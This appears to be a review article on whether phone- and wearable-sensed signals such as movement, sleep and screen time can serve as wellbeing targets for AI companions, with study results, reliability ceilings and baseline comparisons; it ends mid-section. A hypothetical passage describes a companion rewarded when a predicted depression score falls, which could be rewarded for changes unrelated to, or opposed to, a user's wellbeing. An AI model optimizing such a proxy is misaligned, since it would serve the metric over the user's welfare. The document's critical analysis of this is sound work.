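# Passively Sensed Wellbeing Signals as Optimization Targets for AI Companions

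## What phones sense, how wellbeing is measured, and what a target is

Passive sensing means collecting data from a phone or wearable device without asking its owner to do anything. A phone can log location, motion, screen use and calls, and a watch adds heart rate and sleep. For more than a decade, psychologists and computer scientists have used such records to estimate depression, mood and, less often, life satisfaction. A wellbeing signal is a number computed from passively sensed data that stands in for depression, mood or life satisfaction. Much of the literature calls this work "digital phenotyping", a term that also covers short surveys people answer on their phones.

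An AI companion is a conversational AI system that people use for company, emotional support or friendship. Developers can easily collect ratings and time spent in the app as training targets, but a user can give high ratings and spend long hours in an app without being any better off. A passively sensed wellbeing signal looks like an attractive alternative because it is available every day, requires no effort from the user and concerns their life outside the chat. It becomes an optimization target once a developer trains or tunes the companion to improve it. Whether it makes a good target depends a lot on how researchers build the signal.

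### From raw records to a predicted score

Saeb, Zhang and colleagues (2015) describe the whole procedure in *Mobile Phone Sensor Correlates of Depressive Symptom Severity in Daily-Life Behavior*. They recruited 40 people but got enough data from only 28, so the paper's method is more useful than its effect sizes. Their app recorded the phone's GPS location every five minutes and each time the screen turned on or off. They counted readings at 1 km/h or faster as travel. An algorithm then grouped the stationary readings into places, adding places until every reading was within 500 metres of the centre of its group. The researchers excluded screen-on periods shorter than 30 seconds because an incoming message lights up the screen even when nobody is using the phone.

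The next step reduces two weeks of readings to a few features, which are numbers that summarize behaviour. Home stay is the percentage of time a person spends at home. Because a phone has no record of which place is home, Saeb and colleagues defined home as the place where the person is most often between midnight and 6 a.m., provided it is among their three most visited places. None of their participants worked night shifts, but this rule could easily label a hospital as a night nurse's home.

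Location entropy describes how evenly people divide their time among places:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of time at place i. Someone who spends 80% of the time at home and 20% at work has an entropy of about 0.50. With an even split the figure is 0.69. Dividing by ln N, where N is the number of places, gives normalized entropy, which runs from 0 to 1 and comes to 0.72 and 1 in these two cases. In most studies lower entropy goes with more depressive symptoms, but the person with the even split may simply have a longer working day. Saeb and colleagues also computed circadian movement, a measure of how closely someone's movements repeat on a 24-hour cycle.

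Sleep takes more guesswork. *Smartphone-Based Digital Phenotyping Across Health Conditions* (Dumas, Hokayem and colleagues, 2026) reviews 65 studies that relied on phone sensors alone, including one that treated screen activity between midnight and 6 a.m. as a sign of disturbed sleep. If a phone goes unused overnight, researchers can only infer that its owner slept. Wearables help, but they also add inputs. *Framework for Ranking Machine Learning Predictions*, for example, uses 72 daily features drawn from calls, location, conversation, screen use, Wi-Fi, steps, sleep and heart rate.

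Last comes the prediction. In the simplest version the model is a weighted sum,

predicted score = a₀ + a₁F₁ + a₂F₂ + … + aₙFₙ

where the F's are features. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum comes as close as possible to the questionnaire scores of people who supplied both kinds of data. After that the model needs only the features. Many later studies swap the weighted sum for decision trees or neural networks, but the logic stays the same: the model learns to reproduce what people answered on a questionnaire.

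Missing data is a bigger problem than the algebra. Saeb and colleagues lost 12 of their 40 participants because of uncharged phones, missing network coverage and a faulty server connection. *Digital phenotyping for mental health conditions* (Alam, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found wide variation across 47 clinical studies in how researchers cleaned data and defined features. The gaps are not always random. One study in the review lost data disproportionately from manic patients. In another, of people with schizophrenia, measures of data quality, such as the completeness of motion records, were associated with later symptom scores.

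### What researchers check the scores against

A wellbeing signal can be no better than the measure it is based on. Of the 65 studies in the review by Dumas and colleagues, 63% used clinical rating scales, 28% used short surveys in daily life and 14% used diagnoses confirmed by a clinician (some used more than one). Only two studies dealt with general wellbeing, so most of these signals estimate symptoms rather than wellbeing.

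The most common scale for depression is the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ). On the PHQ-9, people rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, each from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), for a total of 0 to 27. The PHQ-8 omits the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm, so its maximum score is 24. The usual cut-off for both is 10.

That cut-off is useful but rough. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* pools 100 studies with 44,503 participants. People with major depression averaged 13 on the PHQ-9 and everyone else averaged 4, but scores varied widely (standard deviations of 6 and 4), and the best cut-off in individual studies ranged from 3 to 18. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* gives a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85 for the cut-off of 10 when compared with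 diagnostic interviews, meaning it correctly identifies 85% of people with major depression and 85% of those without it. In a group of 1,000 people, 100 of whom have major depression, the questionnaire would flag 85 of the 100 and 135 of the other 900, so about 39% of those flagged would have major depression.

Many of the rest have some symptoms. *The PHQ-8 as a measure of current depression in the general population* (2009) reports a telephone survey of 198,678 American adults. Half of those scoring 10 or more met the criteria for major depression, and only 3.5% showed no sign of depression. But the survey applied those criteria to the same eight answers that produced the score, so the agreement looks better than it would against an independent interview.

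Researchers measure momentary mood separately, using ecological momentary assessment (EMA), in which people answer short questions about their current feelings daily or several times a day. In its guidelines for official wellbeing statistics, the OECD (2025) recommends asking about feelings over 24 hours or less, because people remember longer stretches poorly. Depression questionnaires deliberately cover two to four weeks, because nearly everyone has a bad afternoon and depression involves feelings that persist. The OECD also recommends separate scores for positive and negative affect, meaning how strongly people feel pleasant and unpleasant emotions, since someone can feel plenty of both in one day.

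Life satisfaction is a judgment about one's life as a whole. The most common instrument, the Satisfaction With Life Scale, has five statements that people rate from 1 to 7, so totals range from 5 to 35, with 20 as the neutral point. *Digital Phenotyping for Stress, Anxiety, and Mild Depression* (Choi, Ooi and Lottridge, 2024) reviews phone studies, some of which use other scales, such as the Flourishing Scale and the Warwick-Edinburgh Mental Wellbeing Scale. These put more weight on what the OECD calls eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well and that what one does is worthwhile.

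Symptoms can improve while life satisfaction stays low. Meule and Voderholzer (2020), in *Life satisfaction in persons with mental disorders*, followed 9,649 inpatients at a German clinic from admission to discharge. Their average PHQ-9 score fell from 13.4 to 8.6, below the cut-off, but their average life satisfaction rose only from 15.9 to 18.5, which is still slightly dissatisfied. A system that tracked only symptoms would have recorded a success even though many patients were still unhappy with their lives when they went home.

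However, there is decent evidence that depression and wellbeing overlap. *Beyond Depression* (Fors Connolly and Gärling, 2025) analysed answers from 795 people in Sweden and found that an eight-item depression scale, the CES-D 8, correlated above 0.70 with both life satisfaction and emotional wellbeing. The scale also failed statistical tests of whether it measured anything separate. Part of the overlap arises because the CES-D 8 includes items on being happy and enjoying life, which the PHQ-8 does not. Still, the result is a reason not to treat depression and wellbeing as cleanly separate. The safest reading is that the scores usually improve or worsen together, but by amounts that can differ a great deal.

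All of these measures are self-reports, which have errors of their own. According to the OECD, people report higher wellbeing over the phone than face to face, earlier questions affect later answers, and some respondents give the same answer to every question. EMA reduces the memory problem, but *Evaluation of Changes in Depression, Anxiety, and Social Anxiety* notes that it has not proved practical over long periods outside research. A model trained on such answers can average out random errors, but systematic bias is harder to remove because the model learns it as part of what it predicts. The OECD guidelines also rule out letting one member of a household answer for another. A sensor-based estimate likewise scores someone's wellbeing without asking them, though the two are not quite the same.

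### Differences between people and changes within a person

If people who spend more time at home have higher PHQ-8 scores than people who go out more, that is a between-person relation. A within-person relation compares someone with themselves. For example, Anna's score might be higher than usual in weeks when she stays home more than usual. Neither relation implies the other. Remote workers might be less depressed than commuters on average, even if each remote worker feels worse in a week stuck indoors.

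A companion deals with one person over time, so it would depend on the within-person relation, which takes repeated measurement to detect. Saeb and colleagues had each participant fill in the PHQ-9 only once, at the start, so their data allow only comparisons between people. The answers also covered the two weeks before the phones began recording. By contrast, *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility* draws on 2,341 PHQ-8 questionnaires from 290 people, about eight each, and matches each questionnaire to location data from the preceding two weeks. Even a solid within-person relation would not establish whether staying in lowers Anna's mood or low mood keeps her in.

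Three statistics recur in this literature.

- A correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and describes how closely two quantities line up. Among Meule and Voderholzer's patients, depressive symptoms and life satisfaction had a correlation of −0.50 at admission: patients with more symptoms tended to be less satisfied, with many exceptions.
- Variance explained is the square of the correlation when there is a single predictor. At r = −0.50 it is 0.25, so a quarter of the variation in one score goes along with variation in the other. At r = 0.3 it is only 9%.
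- AUC, short for area under the curve, is the chance that a model ranks a random depressed person above a random non-depressed one. An AUC of 0.75 means that it gets 75 of 100 such pairs right, where guessing would get 50.

AUC usually measures how well a model tells different people apart, so it can be high even when the model gives Anna about the same score in her good and bad months.

### How a number becomes a target

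A companion built on a language model generates each reply by sampling from a probability distribution. Optimizing it means shifting those probabilities so that replies followed by a higher reward become more common. A wellbeing signal is hard to use as a reward because it changes over days or weeks. By then the user has exchanged hundreds of messages with the companion, and it is hard to tell which of them helped.

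One solution is a reward model, a second model that scores the companion's replies. The developer trains it on past conversations and what happened to the signal afterwards, so that it can estimate straight away how promising a reply is. Reinforcement learning then does the shifting. The companion produces replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the companion to make high-scoring replies more likely. A common version maximizes

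average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

where β sets how heavily the developer penalizes drift away from the companion's earlier behaviour. The penalty limits how far the companion can go in pursuit of the reward. It does nothing to make the reward more accurate.

An A/B test is cruder and needs no reward model. The developer randomly assigns users to two versions of the companion, compares the average signal after a few weeks and keeps the version that scores higher. Over many rounds, this also pushes the product towards whatever raises the signal, even if nobody trains the model on it directly.

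Consider a hypothetical companion that reads its user's sleep, movement and screen use. Every night a model turns the past two weeks of data into a predicted PHQ-8 score, and the companion's reward is the fall in that score over the following two weeks. With invented weights, and everything in hours per day, the model might be

predicted PHQ-8 = 14 − 0.8 × sleep − 0.3 × time away from home + 0.6 × screen time

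A user who sleeps 6 hours, spends 4 hours away from home and 5 hours on the phone gets a predicted score of 11. Two weeks later, the user sleeps 7 hours, spends 6 hours away from home and 4 hours on the phone, and the predicted score is 9. The companion earns a reward of 2 for the drop. The predicted score is now below the cut-off, though nobody has asked the user how they feel.

The user may feel better, or they may have taken a job with a long commute and started charging the phone in the kitchen overnight, which shows up as longer sleep and less screen time. The reward is 2 in both cases. The PHQ-8 also has no item on self-harm, so even a perfect prediction of the score would contain no direct information about suicidal thoughts.

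Whether such a reward is useful depends on three questions. The first is whether the signal tracks wellbeing, both within a person and between people, and adds anything to a guess based on how that person usually feels. The second is whether it does so for new people. Half of the studies that Dumas and colleagues reviewed had 52 participants or fewer, and a companion's users will differ from those volunteers in age, work, health and phone habits. The third is whether wellbeing improves when a system pushes the signal in the favourable direction. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, gives a reason to doubt that it will. Observational data cannot answer this question, because the weights in the formula come from people whose scores nobody was trying to lower by changing their behaviour.

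## Correlation studies of phone behaviour, depression and life satisfaction

The simplest way to test whether a wellbeing signal tracks wellbeing is to record data from people's phones for a few weeks, give them a questionnaire and correlate the two. Researchers have done this most often with location data and depression. *The Relation Between Passively Collected GPS Mobility Metrics and Depressive Symptoms* (Terhorst, Knauer et al., 2024) pooled 19 such studies with 2,930 participants. On average, people who travel less, visit fewer places and stay home more report more depressive symptoms, but the correlations are weak.

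### Movement and depression

The table gives the pooled between-person correlation for each movement feature. The last column shows the range in which the true correlation in a new, similar study would probably fall.

| Feature | Correlation with depression | 95% confidence interval | Variance explained | Likely range in a new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian movement | −0.36 | −0.71 to 0.12 | 13% | −0.91 to 0.64 |
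| Distance travelled | −0.25 | −0.29 to −0.21 | 6% | −0.30 to −0.20 |
| Normalized entropy | −0.17 | −0.29 to −0.04 | 3% | −0.44 to 0.13 |
| Location variance (how widely GPS readings scatter) | −0.17 | −0.26 to −0.06 | 3% | −0.36 to 0.04 |
| Entropy | −0.13 | −0.23 to −0.04 | 2% | −0.35 to 0.10 |
| Number of places | −0.11 | −0.18 to −0.03 | 1% | −0.25 to 0.04 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | 0.00 to 0.19 | 1% | −0.09 to 0.27 |
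| Time moving | −0.05 | −0.21 to 0.11 | under 1% | −0.45 to 0.36 |
| Speed | −0.01 | −0.07 to 0.06 | under 1% | −0.09 to 0.07 |

Circadian movement ranks first in the table only because five studies disagreed widely. Its interval includes zero, so the 13% means very little. Distance travelled has the strongest statistically secure relation, and it accounts for about 6% of the variation in depression scores. If scores are roughly bell-shaped and we pick two people at random, the one who travels less will be the more depressed about 58% of the time. For time at home the figure is 53%, barely better than chance. The percentages in the table also overlap, because people who travel further usually visit more places and spend less time at home, so they do not add up to a strong signal.

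Small early studies found stronger correlations. In 2016 Saeb and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.38 between number of places and depression in 48 students, more than three times the pooled figure. Sample size probably explains much of the gap. Detecting a correlation of 0.20 with 80% power takes about 194 people, and 15 of the 19 studies had too few. In a study of the median size, 72 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.23 to be statistically significant, so the relation with time at home can only reach significance if it is overestimated.

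If researchers publish the exaggerated results but not the others, the pooled estimate will be too high. Terhorst and colleagues checked for this with Egger's test, which examines whether small studies report systematically different correlations from large ones. They could run it for seven features, and six showed a significant imbalance. For distance, however, the sign in their results indicates that small studies reported weaker relations with depression than large ones, which is the opposite of what selective publication would produce. The result for distance may therefore be more reliable than the rest, although more than half of the participants in that analysis come from one American dataset of 1,046 people.

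None of the 19 studies had a preregistered plan, so researchers could decide how to clean the data and define the features after seeing the results. Only six of the 18 published studies the reviewers checked explained how they handled missing data. The correlations for entropy, number of places and time at home are therefore best treated as upper estimates.

### Phone use compared with asking people

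*Investigating Smartphone-Based Sensing Features for Depression Severity Prediction* (Terhorst, Messner and colleagues, 2025) compared screen, app, call and location features with momentary self-report. Participants rated their mood, energy and stress from 0 to 100 three times a day, and their sleep, social contacts, activity and diet once a day. The researchers then matched two weeks of ratings and phone data to each person's PHQ-8 score.

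Self-reports correlated more strongly with depression severity than phone data did. The correlations were −0.55 for average mood, −0.51 for satisfaction with the quality of social contacts and −0.50 for sleep quality. The strongest correlation for a phone feature was 0.37, for the average length of a screen session. Among the location features, only an index of daily routine had an interval that excluded zero. The interval for distance travelled included zero, although a sample this small could easily miss a correlation of −0.25.

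When the researchers combined features in a regression, they got these results:

| Predictors | Variance in PHQ-8 explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary self-report | 35% | 21% to 50% |
| Phone sensing | 20% | 8% to 36% |
| Both | 45% | 30% to 59% |

Sensing adds 10 percentage points to self-report, the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants to build a wellbeing signal, because it suggests that phones pick up something people's own ratings miss. Sensing alone explains 20%, much more than any single movement feature does.

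But the results will probably be weaker in practice. The researchers started with 102 features, kept those whose correlations had intervals that excluded zero, and then dropped the weakest predictors one by one, all using the same 107 people. Even if none of the 102 features were related to the outcome, about five would pass the first step by chance. The figures are adjusted for the number of predictors in the final model, but not for the ones discarded along the way. Self-report has a different advantage, since someone who tends to answer gloomily will do so in both the daily ratings and the PHQ-8.

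The sample was also narrow: the average age was 23, 78% of participants were women and only 20 people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Terhorst and colleagues had to exclude another 94 people who had filled in the questionnaire, because more than half of their data was missing. The excluded people were similar in age, gender and depression, so excluding them may not have biased the correlations much. But a companion would have a serious practical problem if nearly half of its users had no usable signal.

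### Positive wellbeing and life satisfaction

All of this concerns depression. Evidence on positive wellbeing is much thinner and less encouraging. *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults* (Zhu, Schoedel and colleagues, 2026) studied 553 people with an average age of 42, a far more ordinary group than the student samples common in this field. It used ten features covering app use, travel, walking and cycling, noise, light and screen time. Participants also completed the Warwick-Edinburgh scale, which asks about the past two weeks and covers positive affect, relationships and "positive functioning", such as energy, clear thinking and a sense of competence.

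The researchers thought that combinations of behaviour might matter more than any single behaviour. Two people can have the same average screen time even if one uses the phone moderately every day and the other alternates between days outdoors and days on the sofa. So the researchers first sorted 7,635 days into eight types, such as sedentary days with heavy social media use, and then sorted people into seven lifestyle profiles by their mix of days.

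The profiles did not differ significantly in overall wellbeing, positive affect or relationships. They did differ in positive functioning (P = 0.04), where a "physically active and unplugged" group averaged 3.94 out of 5 and a "mobile and always-on social" group averaged 3.61. That gap is moderate, but it would not be significant after a standard correction for the four outcomes tested, which would require a P value below 0.0125. The always-on group was also the youngest, with an average age of 35, so age may explain some of the gap.

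The 26 people who mostly had indoor days with long screen sessions had the highest average overall wellbeing (3.60), while the 57 who mostly had indoor days with little phone use had the lowest (3.41). These differences could easily be due to chance. Still, a signal that simply penalized staying in would give both groups a poor score, which should worry anyone planning to reward time away from home.

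Individually, the sensed features did little better. Only total screen time correlated significantly with overall wellbeing, at −0.21, which is about 4% of the variance. The correlations for distance travelled (0.10) and social media use (−0.06) were not significant. A regression that combined the profiles with a 15-item personality questionnaire explained half of the variation in overall wellbeing. Since the profiles barely differed, nearly all of that must come from the personality answers.

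Zhu and colleagues point out that an hour in a social media app could be spent talking with friends or watching distressing videos, and the phone log would look the same. They also collected the data in July 2020, when pandemic restrictions limited where people could go and pushed more of their social lives online. The correlations might be stronger in normal times, but this would need to be checked.

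The larger studies of life satisfaction use social media data. *Predicting subjective well-being in a high-risk sample of Russian mental health app users* (Panicheva, Mararitsa and colleagues, 2022) reviews attempts to predict scores on the Satisfaction With Life Scale from digital traces, the records people leave when they use online services. In the earliest, Kosinski and colleagues used the pages that 2,340 Facebook users had liked. Their predictions correlated with the users' actual scores at only 0.17, which explains 3% of the variance.

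People's status updates predict their wellbeing better than their likes do, which is unsurprising because people often use updates to describe how their lives are going. Schwartz and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.33 with the status updates of 2,198 people, and Chen, Gong and colleagues (2017), in *Building a profile of subjective well-being for social media users*, reached 0.36, or 13% of the variance. A few studies of app use found correlations as high as 0.66, but Panicheva and colleagues note that one does not name its wellbeing scale, another does not report all its features, and none mentions testing its model on people whose data were not used to fit it.

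Their own study included 372 users of a Russian self-assessment app who agreed to share private messages, social media data and phone logs. Life satisfaction was associated mostly with vocabulary about social life and emotions. Scores on the WHO-5, a scale of positive mood over the past two weeks, were more closely related to daily rhythms and physical functioning. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a signal based on movement, sleep and screen use would estimate recent mood better than life satisfaction.

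### The ceiling on any prediction

Some of the weakness in these correlations comes from the questionnaires, because people do not give exactly the same answers twice. Kapteyn, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Dimensions of Subjective Well-Being*, use the standard model of this problem:

observed score = true score + random error

The reliability of a scale is the share of variation in observed scores that comes from true scores. To estimate it, researchers ask the same people the same questions twice. If nobody's true score has changed and the errors are independent, the correlation between the two sets of answers equals the reliability. Kapteyn and colleagues surveyed 3,938 Americans twice, on average 27 days apart. The retest correlation was 0.79 for the five-item Satisfaction With Life Scale, between 0.67 and 0.74 for single questions about current life satisfaction, and 0.57 for a question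 about how happy people felt yesterday.

Random error weakens correlations by a known amount, an effect statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the signal × reliability of the questionnaire)

If a signal measured everyone's true life satisfaction without error, the true correlation and the signal's reliability would both be 1. The observed correlation would then be the square root of the questionnaire's reliability, and the share of variance explained would equal that reliability. With a questionnaire reliability of 0.59, the correlation would be at most 0.77 and the variance explained at most 59%. With a reliability of 0.79, the limits would be 0.89 and 79%.

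In the Facebook study, likes had a correlation of 0.17 with life satisfaction, and the life satisfaction scale had a retest correlation of 0.44. The ceiling for a correlation with that scale is √0.44, or 0.66. The likes explained 3% of the variance out of a possible 44%, about one fifteenth. Dividing 0.17 by 0.44 gives almost 40%, but this is the wrong comparison because 0.44 is the ceiling for variance explained.

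The same formula can test whether noisy measurement explains the weak results for movement. Terhorst and colleagues cite a reliability of 0.87 for the PHQ-8, based on how well its items agree with one another. For the sensor data, Sun, Folarin and colleagues tested how well averages from a few days agree with averages from a full two weeks in *Challenges in Using mHealth Data From Smartphones and Wearable Devices to Predict Depression Symptom Severity*. For sleep duration, agreement was only 0.32 with one day of data but 0.91 with eight. If distance travelled has a reliability of 0.90, removing measurement error would strengthen its correlation with depression from −0.25 to about −0.28 and raise the variance explained from 6% to 8%. Better sensors and questionnaires would therefore make little difference, because people who travel equally far differ a great deal in how depressed they are.

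In *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025) used surveys of more than a million people in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States to test how well life satisfaction can be predicted. With standard variables such as age, income, health, employment and marital status, ordinary regression explained 10% to 13% of the variance in life satisfaction among people the model had not seen. The researchers then used nearly all the survey variables, about 450 in the German and British data, leaving out only direct questions about wellbeing and mental health. The best algorithm explained 32% of the variance in Germany, 24% in the United Kingdom and 28% in the United States. Most of the improvement came from the extra variables, while machine learning added between 1 and 3 percentage points over ordinary regression.

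Oparina and colleagues conclude that about 30% is the most anyone can achieve with current survey data. They take their theoretical upper bound of 59% from *The reliability of subjective well-being measures* (2008), for which Krueger and Schkade interviewed 229 women twice, two weeks apart. So even with hundreds of facts about a person, roughly half of what is predictable in principle remains unexplained.

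For a phone, 30% is probably a generous benchmark. The most useful survey variables included health, personality and relationship quality, which a phone can detect only indirectly. Many were also self-reports, so people's answering habits affected both these variables and their life satisfaction ratings. The benchmark is not a strict limit, because months of sensor data might contain information that no survey collects. But a developer who claims to explain much more than 30% of the variance in life satisfaction from movement and screen time alone should have to show very good evidence.

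The 59% figure is less certain than it looks because a retest correlation counts real changes in people's lives between interviews as error. According to Panicheva and colleagues, the retest correlation of the Satisfaction With Life Scale falls from 0.84 over a few weeks to 0.54 over four years, mainly because people's circumstances change. A signal recorded at the same time as the questionnaire could pick up some of that change and exceed the retest correlation. Consistent answering habits, however, count as reliability, so a model that learns them gets closer to the ceiling without estimating wellbeing any better.

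### Cause, and change within one person

As with Anna's weeks at home, a correlation between distance travelled and depression does not show which causes the other, and something else may cause both. Health and employment are good candidates, because they are among the strongest predictors of life satisfaction and also affect how far a person travels. Someone off work with a back injury will move less and may well feel worse, but longer walks will not necessarily help. Terhorst and colleagues found that adjusting for age and gender made little difference to their results, but they could not adjust for everything that might matter.

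If low mood keeps a user at home, the time they spend there is still useful for monitoring their mood. The direction of cause matters much more once a companion tries to change the behaviour, because getting the user to move more may not improve their mood. To find out whether it does, researchers have to run a trial that changes how much people move.

The other gap is in evidence on change over time. Terhorst and colleagues found only three studies with within-person correlations, and their methods differed too much for pooling to make sense. One compared movement with changes in PHQ-9 scores, one modelled each score partly from earlier scores, and one analysed each participant's daily records separately. *Longitudinal Relationships Between Depressive Symptom Severity and Phone-Measured Mobility*, one of the three, found stronger relations within people than between them, which is encouraging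 for a companion that follows one user.

Sun and colleagues got a more mixed result with 479 people in the United Kingdom, Spain and the Netherlands who had a history of recurrent depression. Participants completed a median of nine PHQ-8 questionnaires, one every two weeks, so the researchers could calculate both kinds of correlation for the same features.

| Feature | Between people | Within a person |
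|---|---|---|
| Time of falling asleep | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Steps per day | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Time at home | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Time awake during the night | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Total time with phone unlocked | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Sleep duration | −0.01 | 0.08 |

Steps and time at home show a similar pattern in both columns, but bedtime does not. Although people who go to bed later are more depressed on average, a given person's bedtime had almost no relation to how their depression varied over time. A companion that learned from the first column might spend weeks coaxing Anna into bed earlier, with little reason to expect earlier nights to go with better weeks for her. All the within-person correlations are small. Even steps account for only about 2% of the variation in a person's scores over time.

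Averages can also hide differences in how people change. Sun and colleagues compared each participant's depressed and non-depressed periods and sorted participants into three groups. About 73% changed very little. Another 21% used their phones less when depressed, although a second analysis of total phone time in that group suggested the opposite. The remaining 6% slept longer, woke later and walked less. The groups overlapped considerably, so the exact split is tentative, but oversleeping is a well-known symptom of depression. The hypothetical companion described earlier, which is rewarded when its user sleeps longer, could therefore be rewarded just as people in the smallest group were becoming depressed.

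## Prediction studies and what sensing adds to a person's usual mood

A prediction study is a harder test than a correlation study, which describes records that researchers already have. In a prediction study, researchers fit a model to one part of the records, the training set, and check its predictions on the rest, the test set. Many repeat this with different splits until every record has been in the test set once, which is called cross-validation.

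The mean absolute error is the average distance between predicted and actual scores. Variance explained, or R², compares the model's errors with those of a very simple guess:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared distances from the overall average)

A perfect model has an R² of 100%, and a model that does no better than guessing the overall average has an R² of 0%. On new data, R² can be negative, which means guessing the average would have been more accurate.

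The overall average is a very weak baseline because people differ a lot in how they usually feel. Predicting that Anna will feel the way she usually does is much more accurate. This prediction, called the person-mean baseline, needs some earlier self-reports but no sensors. It matters even more for a companion than for a researcher. The hypothetical companion described earlier is rewarded according to how much a predicted score falls, and Anna's usual level cancels out when we subtract one prediction from the other. The reward can therefore be informative only to the extent that the model accurately predicts changes in her mood.

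### How a model can score well by learning who is who

Suppose four people rate their mood from 0 to 10 every day for a month. Each person's time at home stays about the same from day to day. Their mood is one point above their usual level on half of the days and one point below it on the other half, and these changes are unrelated to time at home.

| Person | Hours at home | Usual mood | Prediction if the model has seen this person | Prediction if it has not |
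|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Ben | 12 | 3 | 3 | 7.5 |
| Carla | 14 | 7 | 7 | 2.5 |
| David | 16 | 2 | 2 | 7 |

If the researchers put randomly chosen days in the test set, a flexible model will have been trained on other days from all four people. It learns that 12 hours at home goes with a mood of 3, and its predictions are never more than a point off. The variance of all the ratings is 7.5 and the average squared error is 1, so R² is 1 − 1/7.5, or 87%. But the hours at home only identify the person. The model cannot distinguish Ben's good days from his bad ones, and the person-mean baseline also scores 87%.

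In the last column, the researchers leave one person out of the training set, and the model predicts that person's mood from whoever spends the most similar amount of time at home. Its predictions miss people's usual mood by 4.5 or 5 points, while guessing 5 for everyone would miss by only 2 or 3.

Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) demonstrated the problem in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, using phone motion data from 30 people. Their model classified six activities, such as walking and climbing stairs. When the same people's records appeared in both the training and test sets, the error was about 2%, even with only two people in the data. When the researchers split the data by person, the error was 27% with two people and about 7% with all 30.

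They also reviewed 62 studies that used phones or wearables to predict clinical outcomes, and 28 of these put records from the same person in both the training and test sets. The median error was 5.6% in those 28 studies and 13.0% in the studies that kept each person's records in one set. The studies covered different conditions, so the way they split the records may not explain the whole gap.

Training on a person's own records is sometimes acceptable. A companion could ask new users for daily ratings for a few weeks and fit a model to them, and Saeb and colleagues accept this as long as the test records come from a different time. But those ratings also give each user's mean, and the model has to predict better than that mean. In *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (2017), Little warns that splitting by person leaves an important problem unsolved.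 It can expose a model that has confused identity with illness, but it doesn't fix the model.

DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, made the case for the person-mean baseline. They used location data to predict daily stress in 15 students, and stress and happiness in 31 members of another university community. For each person they calculated what they call user lift:

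user lift = error of the personal baseline − error of the model

Average user lift was not significantly above zero in any of the six tests. When the model predicted whether a student was stressed on a given day, it was wrong 29.1% of the time, compared with 29.2% for always guessing that student's most common answer.

In the three tests that predicted a level of stress or happiness, the models did slightly worse than the baseline, which was each person's average. The comparison was a little unfair to the models because the researchers calculated that average from all days, including the test days. With 30 days per person, this makes the baseline's error look about 3% smaller, roughly the size of the gap. So the models were probably about as good as the baseline.

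Only about 23% of the studies that DeMasi and colleagues reviewed reported a personal baseline. Most of those studies, like the team's own tests, involved small groups from the general population. People with mood disorders may vary more from day to day, which would leave more for a model to predict.

### Two weeks of mood in 133 adults

Zhu, Yang and Thompson (2026), in *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults*, ran the comparison that most earlier studies left out. Participants answered up to five surveys a day for two weeks, rating four pleasant and four unpleasant feelings from the past hour on a scale of 1 to 7, while their phones recorded location, calls and screen use. The researchers kept the 133 of 179 participants who answered at least 40 surveys, and tested each model on every person's last four surveys, about one day's worth.

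| What the model used | R², negative affect | Mean error | R², positive affect | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person mean | 40.2% | 0.66 | 36.1% | 0.71 |
| Sensing, without the person's identity | 4.6% | 0.89 | 10.8% | 0.87 |
| Identity and time | 38.2% | 0.68 | 35.8% | 0.72 |
| Earlier ratings | 35.5% | 0.66 | 35.4% | 0.71 |
| Identity, time and sensing | 36.6% | 0.66 | 34.8% | 0.70 |
| All of these | 45.2% | 0.62 | 32.5% | 0.70 |

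The full model was a transformer, a neural network that can weigh information from many earlier points in time. For negative affect, its average error was 0.04 points smaller than the person mean's (95% confidence interval 0.015 to 0.065), a very small improvement on a seven-point scale. For positive affect, the average error barely changed and R² fell. Large errors affect R² more, so the full model probably made a few bigger ones.

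Noise in the ratings limits how well any model could predict them. Within-person reliability was 0.64 for negative affect, so about a third of the variation in a person's ratings was noise. The person mean left 60% of the variance unexplained. By a rough calculation, only 38 of those 60 percentage points were predictable, and the full model captured 5 of them.

Even those 5 points may not come from the phone, because the full model also used each person's recent moods and the average and spread of their ratings. The researchers did not run the same transformer without sensor data, which would have isolated what sensing adds. When they removed the average and spread but kept the sensor data, the model no longer beat the person mean. They also tried six time windows, from 1 to 48 hours, with two ways of labelling places, and reported whichever combination had the smallest error on the test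 set, so the sensing models look somewhat better than they would on new data.

The second row of the table applies to a companion that never asks its users how they feel. Sensing alone explained 5% of the variance in negative affect and 11% in positive affect, even though the same people were in the training and test sets.

The relations within each person were also tiny. People felt slightly more positive after visiting a wider variety of places and slightly less positive after time at work. They reported slightly more negative feelings after hours with more phone calls. People may well call someone because they are already upset, but a developer might easily count calls as healthy social contact and reward them.

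### A year of daily ratings

A model might need more than two weeks to learn how a person's phone use relates to their mood. *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* (Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues, 2026) followed 24 students for up to a year. The students rated their sadness, interest, happiness, irritability and stress once a day from 0 to 100. The researchers preregistered the study after collecting the data but before analysing it. They later added an exploratory comparison with a model given only each participant's identity.

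| What the model used | R² across the five ratings |
|---|---|
| Phone features | 14% to 38% |
| Identity | 17% to 50% |
| Phone features and identity | 18% to 50% |
| Phone features, tested on people left out of training | −11% to 1% |

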